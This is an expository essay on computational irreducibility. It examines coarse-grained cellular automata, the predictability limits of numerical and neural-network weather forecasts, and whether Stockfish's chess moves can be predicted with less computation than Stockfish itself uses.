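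Even the highest standard, perfect prediction, distinguishes between cellular automata, so it doesn't make everything emergent. We know a cellular automaton's starting state and rule exactly, so the only obstacle to predicting it is computation. Nobody knows a method for Rule 30 as quick as the binary test for Rule 90, and the difference in computation is already enormous by step one million. We can't predict a real pendulum perfectly either, but that is because our measurements are imperfect and air currents disturb it, which has nothing to do with computation.

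Tabatabaei Ghomi anticipates part of this reply and calls the distinction purely theoretical, because it makes no observable difference among natural systems. That claim is too strong if we can model a natural system so well that the amount of computation required, rather than the quality of the measurements, limits our predictions. But we would have to show this for each system.

Asking for less detail doesn't always make a question easier. The colour of one cell in the centre column of Rule 30 is a single bit, and nobody knows a shortcut for computing it. One of Zwirn's candidates for an irreducible function is the number of the first n starting patterns on some list that are still alive after n generations of the Game of Life. This number is coarse because it ignores what the surviving patterns look like, but it may be impossible to compute without following the patterns.

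Coarse-graining doesn't always remove irreducibility. Some of Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse versions of Rule 110 are as complicated as the original, and they found no coarse version of Rule 30. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites them for his claim that we lose irreducibility whenever we "go to a coarse-grained view", but their results don't support it.

His main conclusion still holds despite these replies. Bedau wanted irreducibility to explain why large-scale features are unpredictable, but Rule 146 shows that a large-scale feature can have a simple formula even if the individual cells turn out to be irreducible. To call a feature emergent in Bedau's sense, we would need to show that there is no shortcut for predicting the feature itself, which nobody can yet do for any feature.

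Sornette attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. He uses Rule 110 as his example of a supposedly irreducible system and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's paper in support. Rule 110 is a poor example, because the only simple coarse rule Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is Rule 0, and the fact that a gas has good variables doesn't imply that Rule 110 does.

### What makes a coarse description informative

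A coarse description that satisfies the commutation condition is always true, but it is informative only if its predictions differ between the situations we want to tell apart. Rule 0 is an uninformative description of Rule 110 because it makes the same prediction for every starting row.

The starting states also affect how informative a description is. Rule 128 is useful for predicting Rule 146 if the row begins with long black stretches. If each cell instead starts black or white at random, a coarse cell is black after t coarse steps only if 3(2t + 1) particular cells all started black. After three coarse steps, the chance of this is about one in two million. The coarse row is then almost entirely white, so predicting it tells us little more than that black blocks are rare.

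One way to measure this is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Weeks's thesis, *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, applies it to different coarse-grainings. But a description can provide many bits about a system and still leave out the information we need. For example, we can use the coarse version of Rule 184 to find traffic jams, but not to find out whether a particular car is in the left or right cell of its block.

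Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that the choice of description is only partly ours. The system determines which groupings have a rule of their own, and we choose among those according to what we want to know. We can choose a grouping for Rule 184 that shows the traffic jams, but nobody had found any valid grouping for Rule 30 by the time of Song and Grochow's search.

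## The weather: forecasting a system whose details cannot be followed

Unlike someone running a cellular automaton, weather forecasters have only an approximate rule and an incomplete, slightly wrong starting state. Chaos, the growth of small errors, therefore limits their predictions no matter how much computing power they have. If the atmosphere is also irreducible, they face a separate obstacle that better measurements would not remove.

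### Chaos and the two-week limit

A process can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.141592653..., and at each step multiplies it by ten and drops the digit in front of the decimal point. The first step gives 0.41592653... and the second gives 0.1592653.... To find the number after a thousand steps, we can skip the first thousand digits after the decimal point. But if we know only the first six digits, we know nothing about the number after six steps, however much computing power we have, because each step makes any error ten times larger.

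Errors in weather forecasts grow more slowly. In 1966 Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days (cited in Vonich and Hakim, 2025, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*). Suppose a forecast starts with a typical temperature error of 1 degree, and temperatures on two random days of the same season typically differ by 7 degrees. At that rate, the error reaches 2 degrees after five days, 4 after ten and about 7 after fourteen, when the forecast is no better than the temperature of a random day that season. Halving the initial error would gain another five days, but a useful forecast for day 100 would need a starting state about 150,000 times as accurate.

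In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because errors at small scales grow faster and then spread to larger ones. If errors always doubled at the same rate, each halving of the initial error would add the same amount of time to a forecast, and good enough measurements would make a forecast of any length possible. Suppose instead that the first halving adds five days, the second adds two and a half, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Even infinitely many halvings would then add only ten days. Meteorologists call this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect, and Lorenz's work made about two weeks the standard estimate of it.

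Current estimates are slightly longer. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate of about 15 days for the mid-latitudes if the errors in today's starting states were ten times smaller. Simulations detailed enough to represent thunderstorms gave about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts extends some skill to about 23 days.

### How a numerical forecast works

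A numerical forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few values for each, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, instead of following the air's roughly 10^44 molecules. In 2022 the most detailed global forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used a 9-kilometre grid, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon. Covering the Earth at that spacing takes more than six million columns of boxes.

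At each step, the computer uses the equations for motion, heat and moisture to find how fast each value is changing, then multiplies that rate by the length of the step. If the temperature in a box is falling by 0.6 degrees an hour, a ten-minute step lowers it by 0.1 degrees. The computer then recalculates all the rates for the next step. At ten minutes a step, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps. Operational models use more refined arithmetic, but they also need short steps, and smaller boxes generally require shorter steps. Halving the width of the boxes gives four times as many columns and about twice as many steps, so the forecast takes about eight times as much computation.

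Two atmospheres can have the same average values in every box of a weather model but different clouds inside the boxes, and will then develop differently. The boxes therefore don't meet the exact condition that makes Rule 128 a valid coarse version of Rule 146, so numerical models use approximate formulas for the average effect of clouds and other details smaller than a box. In May 2026, ECMWF revised its formulas for the clouds that cause sudden heavy rain, partly because its forecasts kept too much rain in one place (ECMWF, 2026).

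The starting state is also an estimate. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre produces this estimate, called an analysis, by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. To allow for errors in the analysis, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 out of 50 forecasts show rain in Paris on Friday, the ensemble gives a 30 percent chance of rain.

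### Forecasts from neural networks

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes much larger steps. It is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers tuned these numbers on decades of past weather until the network could closely predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to ten days in only 40 steps. GenCast, from 2024, produces an ensemble. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of the field, summarises the developers' results for both models.

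ECMWF now runs its own networks alongside its numerical forecasts. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time and became operational in February 2025. AIFS ENS, which produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts, followed in July (ECMWF, 2025), and second versions of both went live in May 2026. ECMWF compared AIFS with its numerical system in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). Some of the best results so far come from Google's latest network, which Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) present in *WeatherNext 3*.

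| Network | Time to make a forecast | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 10 days in under a minute on one chip | Better than ECMWF's single numerical forecast on over 90% of 1,380 measures | Lee |
| GenCast | 15 days in 8 minutes | Better than ECMWF's numerical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures | Lee |
| AIFS | 10 days in about 2.5 minutes on one A100 graphics processor (AIFS Single) | Errors 5 to 15% lower than the numerical system's for most variables | Moldovan and colleagues; ECMWF |
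| WeatherNext 3 | 15 days, 64 forecasts, in an assumed hour at most, including distribution | About 10% better than the second version of AIFS ENS in the first week, above ground level | Rasp and colleagues |

Google made the WeatherNext 3 comparison itself, and it covers only six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3 gained about six hours of forecast range over its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, in a little over a year. Numerical forecasts have traditionally gained about a day per decade.

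The networks have also done well on hurricanes. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary comparison for 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US numerical model. The comparison did not include ECMWF's numerical model, which has historically been better than the US one.

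Numerical forecasts need a supercomputer. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for Alpine renewable energy, AIFS is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. Lee reports that the US weather agency's network makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing resources that the agency's numerical model needs. These figures exclude training, which took about three more days on a supercomputer for AIFS Single.

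### Dependence on numerical models, and extremes

Most of these networks still depend on numerical models. They are trained mainly on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a numerical model. They also start each forecast from a numerical analysis, and ECMWF notes that changes to the numerical system can therefore affect AIFS. WeatherNext 3 adds recent satellite images to the analysis, and ECMWF is testing a network that works from observations alone.

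The networks can also predict impossible weather because their basic design doesn't enforce physical laws. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by adding a final layer that turns negative values into zero, which also improved the rain forecasts.

Researchers disagree about whether the networks can predict unprecedented weather. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two other networks on record heat, cold and wind. They found that the networks underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, and that ECMWF's numerical forecast did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, call this comparison unfair. Developers usually train networks that make single forecasts to minimise the squared error, which leads them to predict the average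 of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 44 degrees, the best such forecast is 40, which misses the even chance of breaking a record of 42. A single numerical forecast would instead give either 36 or 44.

Ensembles avoid this problem, and the networks do much better when researchers compare ensembles. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 percent of the heat records set on land in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's numerical ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For WeatherNext 2 the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A standard statistical correction reduced the numerical ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 percent, but the networks still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

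*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that the networks were ahead for heat and cold records. For wind, the networks' advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. When the paper re-examined single forecasts from 2020, the ranking of the models could reverse depending on which dataset was treated as the true weather.

Both studies of ensembles cover only one year. Also, a local record may have precedents elsewhere. London first passed 40°C in July 2022, but such heat is familiar in Seville. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), networks can learn from similar events in other regions. The networks' success with local records is therefore weaker evidence that they can forecast conditions new to the whole planet.

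### Does this make the weather reducible?

The networks are faster than numerical models only by a roughly constant factor, so they are not shortcuts. AIFS needs twice as many steps for a twenty-day forecast as for a ten-day one, and so does a numerical model. The networks' speed shows that numerical models do more computation than forecasters need, but because the networks predict only a coarse description of the atmosphere, it is not evidence about whether an exact prediction could be shortened.

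Less detail can be enough, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, because a network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small, fast processes without reproducing their rapid error growth. They studied Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They counted a forecast as skilful while its predicted departures from normal weather had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. The 24-hour network remained skilful for 9.3 days, but the one-hour network for only 2.0. In the one-hour network, tiny errors grew rapidly from small scales to large ones, much as they do in numerical models. The 24-hour network's forecasts were still chaotic but did not show this rapid growth.

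The one-hour network may also be less accurate because it takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add its own error. Experiments with Lorenz 96, a set of equations that models a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, help separate the two explanations. A network trained on all the variables with the shortest step made errors about seven times as large as those of a network trained on only the slow variables with a step ten times longer. A network that took the shortest steps but was trained only on the slow variables did not show the rapid growth of tiny errors. So taking many steps isn't enough to cause that growth, although it may explain part of Pangu-Weather's loss of accuracy.

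The missing butterfly effect also weakens claims that neural networks have broken the two-week limit on forecasting. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the actual weather. This reduced the error after ten days by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to make the adjustments. When they used the same starting states in Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast. Since small errors grow too slowly in such networks, the result is weak evidence about the limit in the real atmosphere.

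### Why climate averages are easier to predict

Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January. In the multiplication by ten, too, the average is predictable even though individual values are not. If we know only six digits of the starting number, we know nothing about the number at step 100, but for almost every starting number, the average over a long run is close to one half.

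Climate is the long-term statistics of weather, such as the average temperature and the frequency of storms. It depends mainly on conditions such as sunlight, the composition of the atmosphere and the state of the oceans and ice, and much less on the exact weather today. For example, we can estimate one global average from the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it radiates:

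S(1 − a)/4 = σT⁴

Here S is the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and a is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the sunlight, and σ is a physical constant. Solving for T gives about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C, the temperature at which the Earth would radiate as much energy as it absorbs. The surface is more than 30 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat. We can also calculate, without simulating the weather, that T would rise by about 0.6 degrees if the Earth absorbed 1 percent more sunlight.

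We can't use the equation to predict how rainfall in Spain will change. For such questions, climate scientists have to assume how greenhouse gas emissions will change, then simulate decades of weather on a grid and average the results. They don't expect the individual days to be right. So a climate average may be predictable and still take a great deal of step-by-step simulation.

Forecasts for the coming weeks and months fall between weather and climate. ECMWF says it is very challenging to predict average conditions three or four weeks ahead. Its seasonal forecasts had only modest skill in 2025, partly because there was no strong El Niño or La Niña. These warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific affect weather elsewhere for months.

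Neural networks can already reproduce important climate statistics from detailed simulations. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the coarse data that helps networks predict next week's weather may leave out physics that matters over decades, including some that determines how the climate responds to change.

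## Stockfish's next move: what an exact prediction costs

Stockfish is a chess program that plays better than any human. Its developers publish the source code, and a chess position can be recorded without the measurement errors that affect weather forecasts. Anyone who wants to predict Stockfish's next move can therefore know the rule and the starting state exactly, so the only obstacle is computation. A second copy with the same settings will find the same move with the same amount of computation. Predicting who will win usually takes far less work, but nobody has found a method that reliably gives the exact move with less computation.

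The current version is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. According to Stockfish's release announcement, it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in tests. The difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to predict their results, and a 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56 percent.

### Searching a tree of moves

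Stockfish compares moves by examining what could follow them. The possible moves, the replies to each move, and so on form a search tree. Each position in the tree is a node, and a single move by one player is a ply.

The simplest way to search the tree is called minimax. The program scores every position at the end of a branch, with higher scores for positions that are better for White. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is.

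A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a search of ten plies (five moves by each player) ends in 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15, positions. In a speed test in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, a computer running 16 threads (parallel streams of computation) searched 13.6 million positions a second. At that speed, the ten-ply search would take more than six years.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. In this example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program examines them from left to right:

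| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Score of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | skipped | skipped | at most 1 |
| C | 6 | 2 | skipped | at most 2 |

Black's best reply to A leaves a score of 3. Black's first reply to B leaves a score of 1, and the other replies can't raise B's score, so the program rejects B without checking them. It can also reject C after checking two replies. It has chosen A after evaluating six of the nine final positions, and the other three could not have changed its choice.

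How many scores the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves and replies. If the skipped scores are 7, 4 and 8, a program that examines B first, then C, then A has to look at all nine scores. If it examines A first and starts with Black's best reply to each move, it needs to look at only five.

An exact search of ten plies has to examine at least 2 × 35^5 − 1 final positions, or about 1.05 × 10^8. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, we need only one good move at each of White's five turns but every possible reply at each of Black's, which gives 35^5 final positions. To prove that White can't get more, we need every White move and one good reply to each, which gives another 35^5. The two sets share one position, so we subtract one. The same computer could search all 1.05 × 10^8 positions in about eight seconds.

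Ideal alpha-beta is therefore a shortcut for minimax, since its work grows roughly as the square root of the number of final positions. Stockfish already uses alpha-beta, so using it to predict Stockfish's move saves no work over running Stockfish.

Stockfish uses iterative deepening to put good moves first. It searches to depth 1, then starts again and searches to depth 2, then to depth 3, and so on, each time beginning with the best move from the previous round. In an ideal alpha-beta search with 35 moves per position, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average, so the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the work of the last one.

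### Leaving out most of the moves

Alpha-beta alone would still limit Stockfish to fairly shallow searches. Stockfish searches much deeper by also skipping moves that could matter but probably don't. Its 2025 source code handles each position in 21 numbered steps, most of which decide whether to examine the position further. Tracing the code therefore means following many lines of play and working through many instructions at each position.

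Before searching a position, Stockfish checks whether it has a stored result for that position. Different move orders can lead to the same position, for example 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4. If the stored result comes from a deep enough search, Stockfish can often reuse it instead of searching again. Hashlife saves work in the Game of Life by the same method.

If there is no usable result, Stockfish can reduce the search in several ways:

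- It can let the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid. If the position is still good enough after the opponent's free move, Stockfish stops examining it. With 12 plies left to search, this test takes at most 3 plies. Stockfish omits the test when the side to move has only a king and pawns, because in such endgames having to move is often a disadvantage.
- Near the end of a branch, it skips quiet moves (roughly, those that capture nothing) after trying enough others. With 3 plies left, it usually skips the remaining quiet moves once it reaches the sixth move, or the twelfth if the player's position has been improving.
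- It searches later moves less deeply than earlier ones. If one turns out better than expected, it searches that move again to the full depth.

Stockfish also searches some lines more deeply. If one move seems much better than all the alternatives, Stockfish can extend that line by up to three plies. When it reaches the planned depth, it keeps examining captures until the position is quiet. Otherwise, it might count a pawn that White's queen has just taken but not Black's capture of the queen on the next move.

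As a result, "depth 20" no longer means that Stockfish has examined every line of play within 20 plies. According to Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 examined only about 1.5 moves per ply on average by depth 50. That works out at about 640 million positions, compared with roughly 10^77 for the full tree. Unlike alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can change the answer. Stockfish misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth, according to the FAQ.

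### Scoring positions with a small network

Stockfish's search rarely reaches checkmate, so it has to estimate how good the positions are where the search stops. It used to do this with formulas that chess experts wrote by hand for things like king safety and pawn structure. The developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the old formulas in August 2023. By then, according to Stockfish's documentation, the formulas were about 250 Elo points weaker than the network.

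The network takes less than a millionth of a second to score a position, partly because most of the board stays the same after a move. In its simplest form, the network's first layer adds together one list of numbers for each piece, determined by the piece and its square. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a white knight on g1 and adds the one for a white knight on f3, instead of adding up all the lists again. The name NNUE refers to this feature, and Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* expands it as "efficiently updatable neural network".

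Even so, the network typically halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second. The program still became much stronger, because better scores more than made up for the slower search. The developers trained the version 19 network on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from a much larger network belonging to another program, Leela Chess Zero.

### Counting the positions

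Here is an older version of Stockfish searching the starting position of a game. The counts are cumulative:

| Depth | Positions searched | Best move so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | e4 |
| 2 | 66 | d4 |
| 3 | 120 | e4 |
| 4 | 144 | d4 |
| 5 | 174 | d4 |
| 6 | 1,303 | e4 |
| 7 | 3,126 | d4 |
| 8 | 5,791 | Nf3 |
| 9 | 8,541 | Nf3 |
| 10 | 20,978 | e4 |
| 11 | 29,040 | e4 |
| 12 | 41,207 | e4 |

There are exactly 4,865,609 ways to play the first five plies of a chess game, and Stockfish finished its depth-5 search after searching 174 positions. By depth 12 it had searched 41,207, which took less than a fifth of a second. A person who checked one position a second without a break would need about 11 hours to check that many.

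Ten million positions is a tiny search. The 16-thread computer finishes it in about three quarters of a second, but a person retracing it at one position a second would need about 116 days. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second, and a person would need almost 16 years to retrace one second of that search. Both estimates are optimistic, since nobody could do the network's arithmetic for a position in one second.

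### Making the move reproducible

"Stockfish's move" is not well defined until we specify how we run it. To get the same move twice, we have to fix the following:

- The version of the program and its network.
- The settings, including the amount of memory for stored results and any endgame tables. At reduced skill levels, Stockfish deliberately plays a weaker move some of the time.
- The number of threads, which has to be one.
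- The contents of the memory, which is easiest if it starts empty.
- The position and the moves that led to it, because a position that occurs three times is a draw.
- The stopping point, as a depth or a number of positions instead of a number of seconds.

The documentation has an example of why the last condition matters. It shows the search in the table twice, on runs at different speeds. The positions searched, the scores and the moves are identical at every depth through 12. But the user stopped the first run after 45,531 positions and the second after 51,476. Both runs gave e4 as the best move, but the predicted reply was e6 in the first and c5 in the second. In a real game, the clock usually ends the search, so the computer's speed can affect the move.

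Running Stockfish on several threads causes a different problem, because the same search can then give different results. The threads share their stored results, and small differences in timing determine which thread stores a result first. In the forum thread *stockfish different evaluation values*, a user ran the same search twice with several threads and got two different moves, with scores that differed by only two hundredths of a pawn. With one thread, the output was identical, but only if the user restarted Stockfish to clear its memory.

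Even changing the size of the memory can change the move, as a post in *Stockfish randomicity* (2023) points out, although a search with one thread is deterministic. Each stored result takes 10 bytes, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish*, so the standard 16 megabytes hold roughly 1.6 million. Longer searches have to overwrite old results, and the amount of memory affects which ones survive.

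Some choices also depend on the number of positions searched so far. The 2025 code uses this count to score a draw as slightly above or slightly below zero, so the variation isn't random, although a comment in the code calls it a "small random component". Near the planned depth, a new move with exactly the same score as the best one so far can replace it only when the count is a multiple of 16. Someone who found the same scores by another method could therefore still predict the wrong move in a close case, unless they also knew the count.

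Stockfish's developers use this sensitivity to identify versions of the program. They run each version on a standard set of positions to depth 13 and record the total number of positions searched. For Stockfish 19 the total is 2,497,913. If two copies give different totals, their search code or networks differ. A reply in the forum thread *Layman question on Stockfish bench* advises treating the total as "mostly a random number", because it doesn't show whether a change has made the search more efficient in general.

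Organisations that compare computers fix the conditions in the same way. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, part of a standard set of speed tests, runs Stockfish with one thread and a fixed memory size, and has it search fixed positions to depth 26.

### Predicting the move with a shallower search

The simplest way to predict Stockfish's move with less computation is to stop its search early. In the table, a search to depth 5 takes less than half a percent of the work of a search to depth 12, but it gives d4 instead of e4. A search to depth 10 gives e4 with about half the work. Five of the eleven shallower searches give the same move as depth 12.

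That is only one position, and it is unusually hard to predict because several first moves are about equally good. A shallower search will predict Stockfish's move much better when one side can win a queen without losing anything in return. Stockfish's time management relies on this difference. In the 2025 code, if the best move hasn't changed for more than eight search depths, Stockfish allots about half as much time as it would after a recent change. It can also stop early if 97 percent of the positions it has searched followed from one move.

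But a stable choice can still change at the next depth, and a shallower search doesn't show when that will happen. Because Stockfish uses iterative deepening, a search to depth 10 is the first part of a search to depth 12, not a different method of prediction.

### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase provides a shortcut for positions with few pieces. It stores the result of every position up to a certain number of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. Programmers build it backwards from the checkmates. They mark a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position already known to be lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. They repeat this until they can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

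In the longest known win with seven pieces, checkmate takes 549 moves with perfect play. Searching a tree that deep is impossible, but the tablebase gives the result in one lookup. The tablebase has to be built first, and storing it takes about 17 terabytes for seven pieces. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, more than the number of molecules in the atmosphere, so nobody will extend the method to the whole game by storing each position.

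A tablebase is also not always enough to predict Stockfish's move, because several moves may keep a win. When Stockfish has a tablebase that covers the position, it removes the moves that would spoil the result and then searches the rest. If only one move remains, Stockfish plays it immediately, and we can predict it exactly from the tablebase. Otherwise, we still have to run the search to find out which winning move it will play.

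Endgame tablebases make little difference to Stockfish in ordinary games. Tablebases for up to six pieces improved Stockfish 15 by 2.7 Elo points, according to measurements in Stockfish's *Useful data*.

### Chess networks that don't search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the search altogether in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took ten million human games played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which gave about 15 billion scores. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict these scores. Their largest network had 270 million adjustable numbers. To choose a move, it scores each legal move once, without looking at any replies, and plays the highest-scoring one.

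In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which very few human players achieve. It chose the same move as Stockfish in about 69 percent of test positions. This is a good result for a method that examines no later positions, but it is far from exact prediction. If the network had an independent 69 percent chance of matching each move, its chance of predicting 40 in a row would be less than one in two million.

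Many of the mismatches are harmless, because two moves are often about equally good. But the network was also weaker, with a rating of about 2300 in a tournament between programs, compared with about 2700 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a perfect copy of Stockfish's judgement was not yet possible.

Some of the network's failures came from its lack of search. When many moves were winning, it scored them nearly the same and could switch between them without ever delivering checkmate, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to help in such positions. The network's input is also only the current position, so it can't detect when a move will produce the same position for the third time.

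Leaving out the search doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of computation. Stockfish needed the equivalent of about 24 years on one processor to produce the training scores. By a rough count, the trained network needs 40 billion arithmetic operations to score one move, which is probably no fewer than Stockfish used in its 50 milliseconds. The network's advantage is that it can do most of these operations at the same time on a graphics processor, whereas in a search, earlier results determine what to examine next.

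Later networks are more efficient. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) gave a transformer a better way to represent how squares relate to one another, and it matched the strength of Ruoss and colleagues' network with about a thirtieth of the computation. A good approximation therefore takes less computation, but it is still not an exact prediction.

### Does such a network skip the steps?

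A network that examines no later positions might still work out future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in the large network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a search, but the study used the network alone. The network processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

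The main experiment used puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent has one good reply, and the player's next move completes the tactic. The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. Then they copied the network's numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one and measured how much this reduced the probability the network gave to the correct first move. The square where the player's second move would land often had an unusually large effect, even though nothing happens there on the first move.

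They also trained a simple program to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92 percent of the time. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve and that had one clear line of play, so the results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position, or that it compares many lines as Stockfish does.

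In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments and found signs that the network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it sometimes considered more than one line. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek converted the numbers after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had ended there. The moves from later layers were better and solved more puzzles. But the ranking of the moves stayed quite different from the final ranking until late in the network. In some puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move and a later layer replaced it with a wrong but often safer one. Much as with Stockfish, stopping this network early is therefore an unreliable way to predict its final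 move.

The network skips Stockfish's step-by-step search through thousands of positions and seems to replace some of it with a limited look-ahead of its own. This doesn't meet Zwirn and Delahaye's requirement that every method must pass near the intermediate states, but it isn't a counterexample, because the network doesn't always reproduce Stockfish's move. Search still has an advantage on hard positions. In *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022), Stockfish did better than Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame problem with a long and surprising solution.

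### What mathematicians have proved about chess

Nobody has proved that Stockfish's move is irreducible. The strongest theorem about the difficulty of chess concerns a generalised game on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in this game takes time that grows exponentially with a power of n. They did this by showing how to translate problems that need exponential time into chess positions. Such problems exist by the time hierarchy theorem, so the result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, unlike the belief that Rule 110 has no drastic parallel speed-up.

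The proof allows games to last exponentially many moves. In real chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If a similar rule limits the generalised game to a number of moves that grows only as a power of n, the problem is probably still very hard, but nobody has proved that it needs exponential time.

We can't learn much from either version about an 8 × 8 board. The board has finitely many positions, so in principle a table could list the right answer for each one, and looking up an answer would take a fixed amount of time. Stockfish's search has a maximum depth of 245, so a finite table could also list its move for every position and depth. This table is far too large to build, but because it is finite, a definition based on what happens as n goes to infinity doesn't apply to the released program. To use such a definition, we would first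 have to define a version of Stockfish for larger boards or unlimited depths.

Even then, finding a perfect move and predicting Stockfish's move are different problems. A program that always played the first legal move in alphabetical order would be trivial to predict, however hard chess is. And an easy way to play perfect chess wouldn't predict the positions in which Stockfish makes mistakes.

The minimum number of positions that alpha-beta must search is also a proved limit, but it applies only when the scores at the ends of the tree could be anything and the only way to learn about them is to look them up one by one. In chess, similar positions tend to have similar scores. Stockfish uses this similarity to prune, which is how it finished its depth-10 search after 20,978 positions, whereas an ideal alpha-beta search of a typical ten-ply tree needs about 105 million.

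The remaining evidence comes from years of attempts to improve Stockfish. If someone found a way to get its depth-30 move with a tenth of the work, the developers could add it to Stockfish and search deeper in the same time. They and hundreds of volunteers constantly test ideas for improving the search, so they would probably have found a large and easy saving. But they are looking for stronger moves, and most of their successful ideas change which moves Stockfish plays. Far fewer people have looked for a faster way to find the exact move an existing version would choose.

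## Stockfish's win: when "it wants to win" is enough

If Stockfish plays a club player tomorrow, it will almost certainly win, but we can't say what it will play on move 20. Finding that move would take about as much computation as Stockfish itself uses, and we would first need to know how its opponent had played. To predict the result, we only need to describe Stockfish as wanting to win and know that it is much stronger than its opponent. This is a goal description, which predicts a system's behavior from what the system brings about instead of from how it works. Using one takes almost no computation, but it can predict only some things, and the prediction can be wrong.

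### Predicting the result from ratings

Chess players already have a formula for predicting results. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. E doesn't quite determine the chance of winning, because 99 wins and one loss give the same score as 98 wins and two draws.

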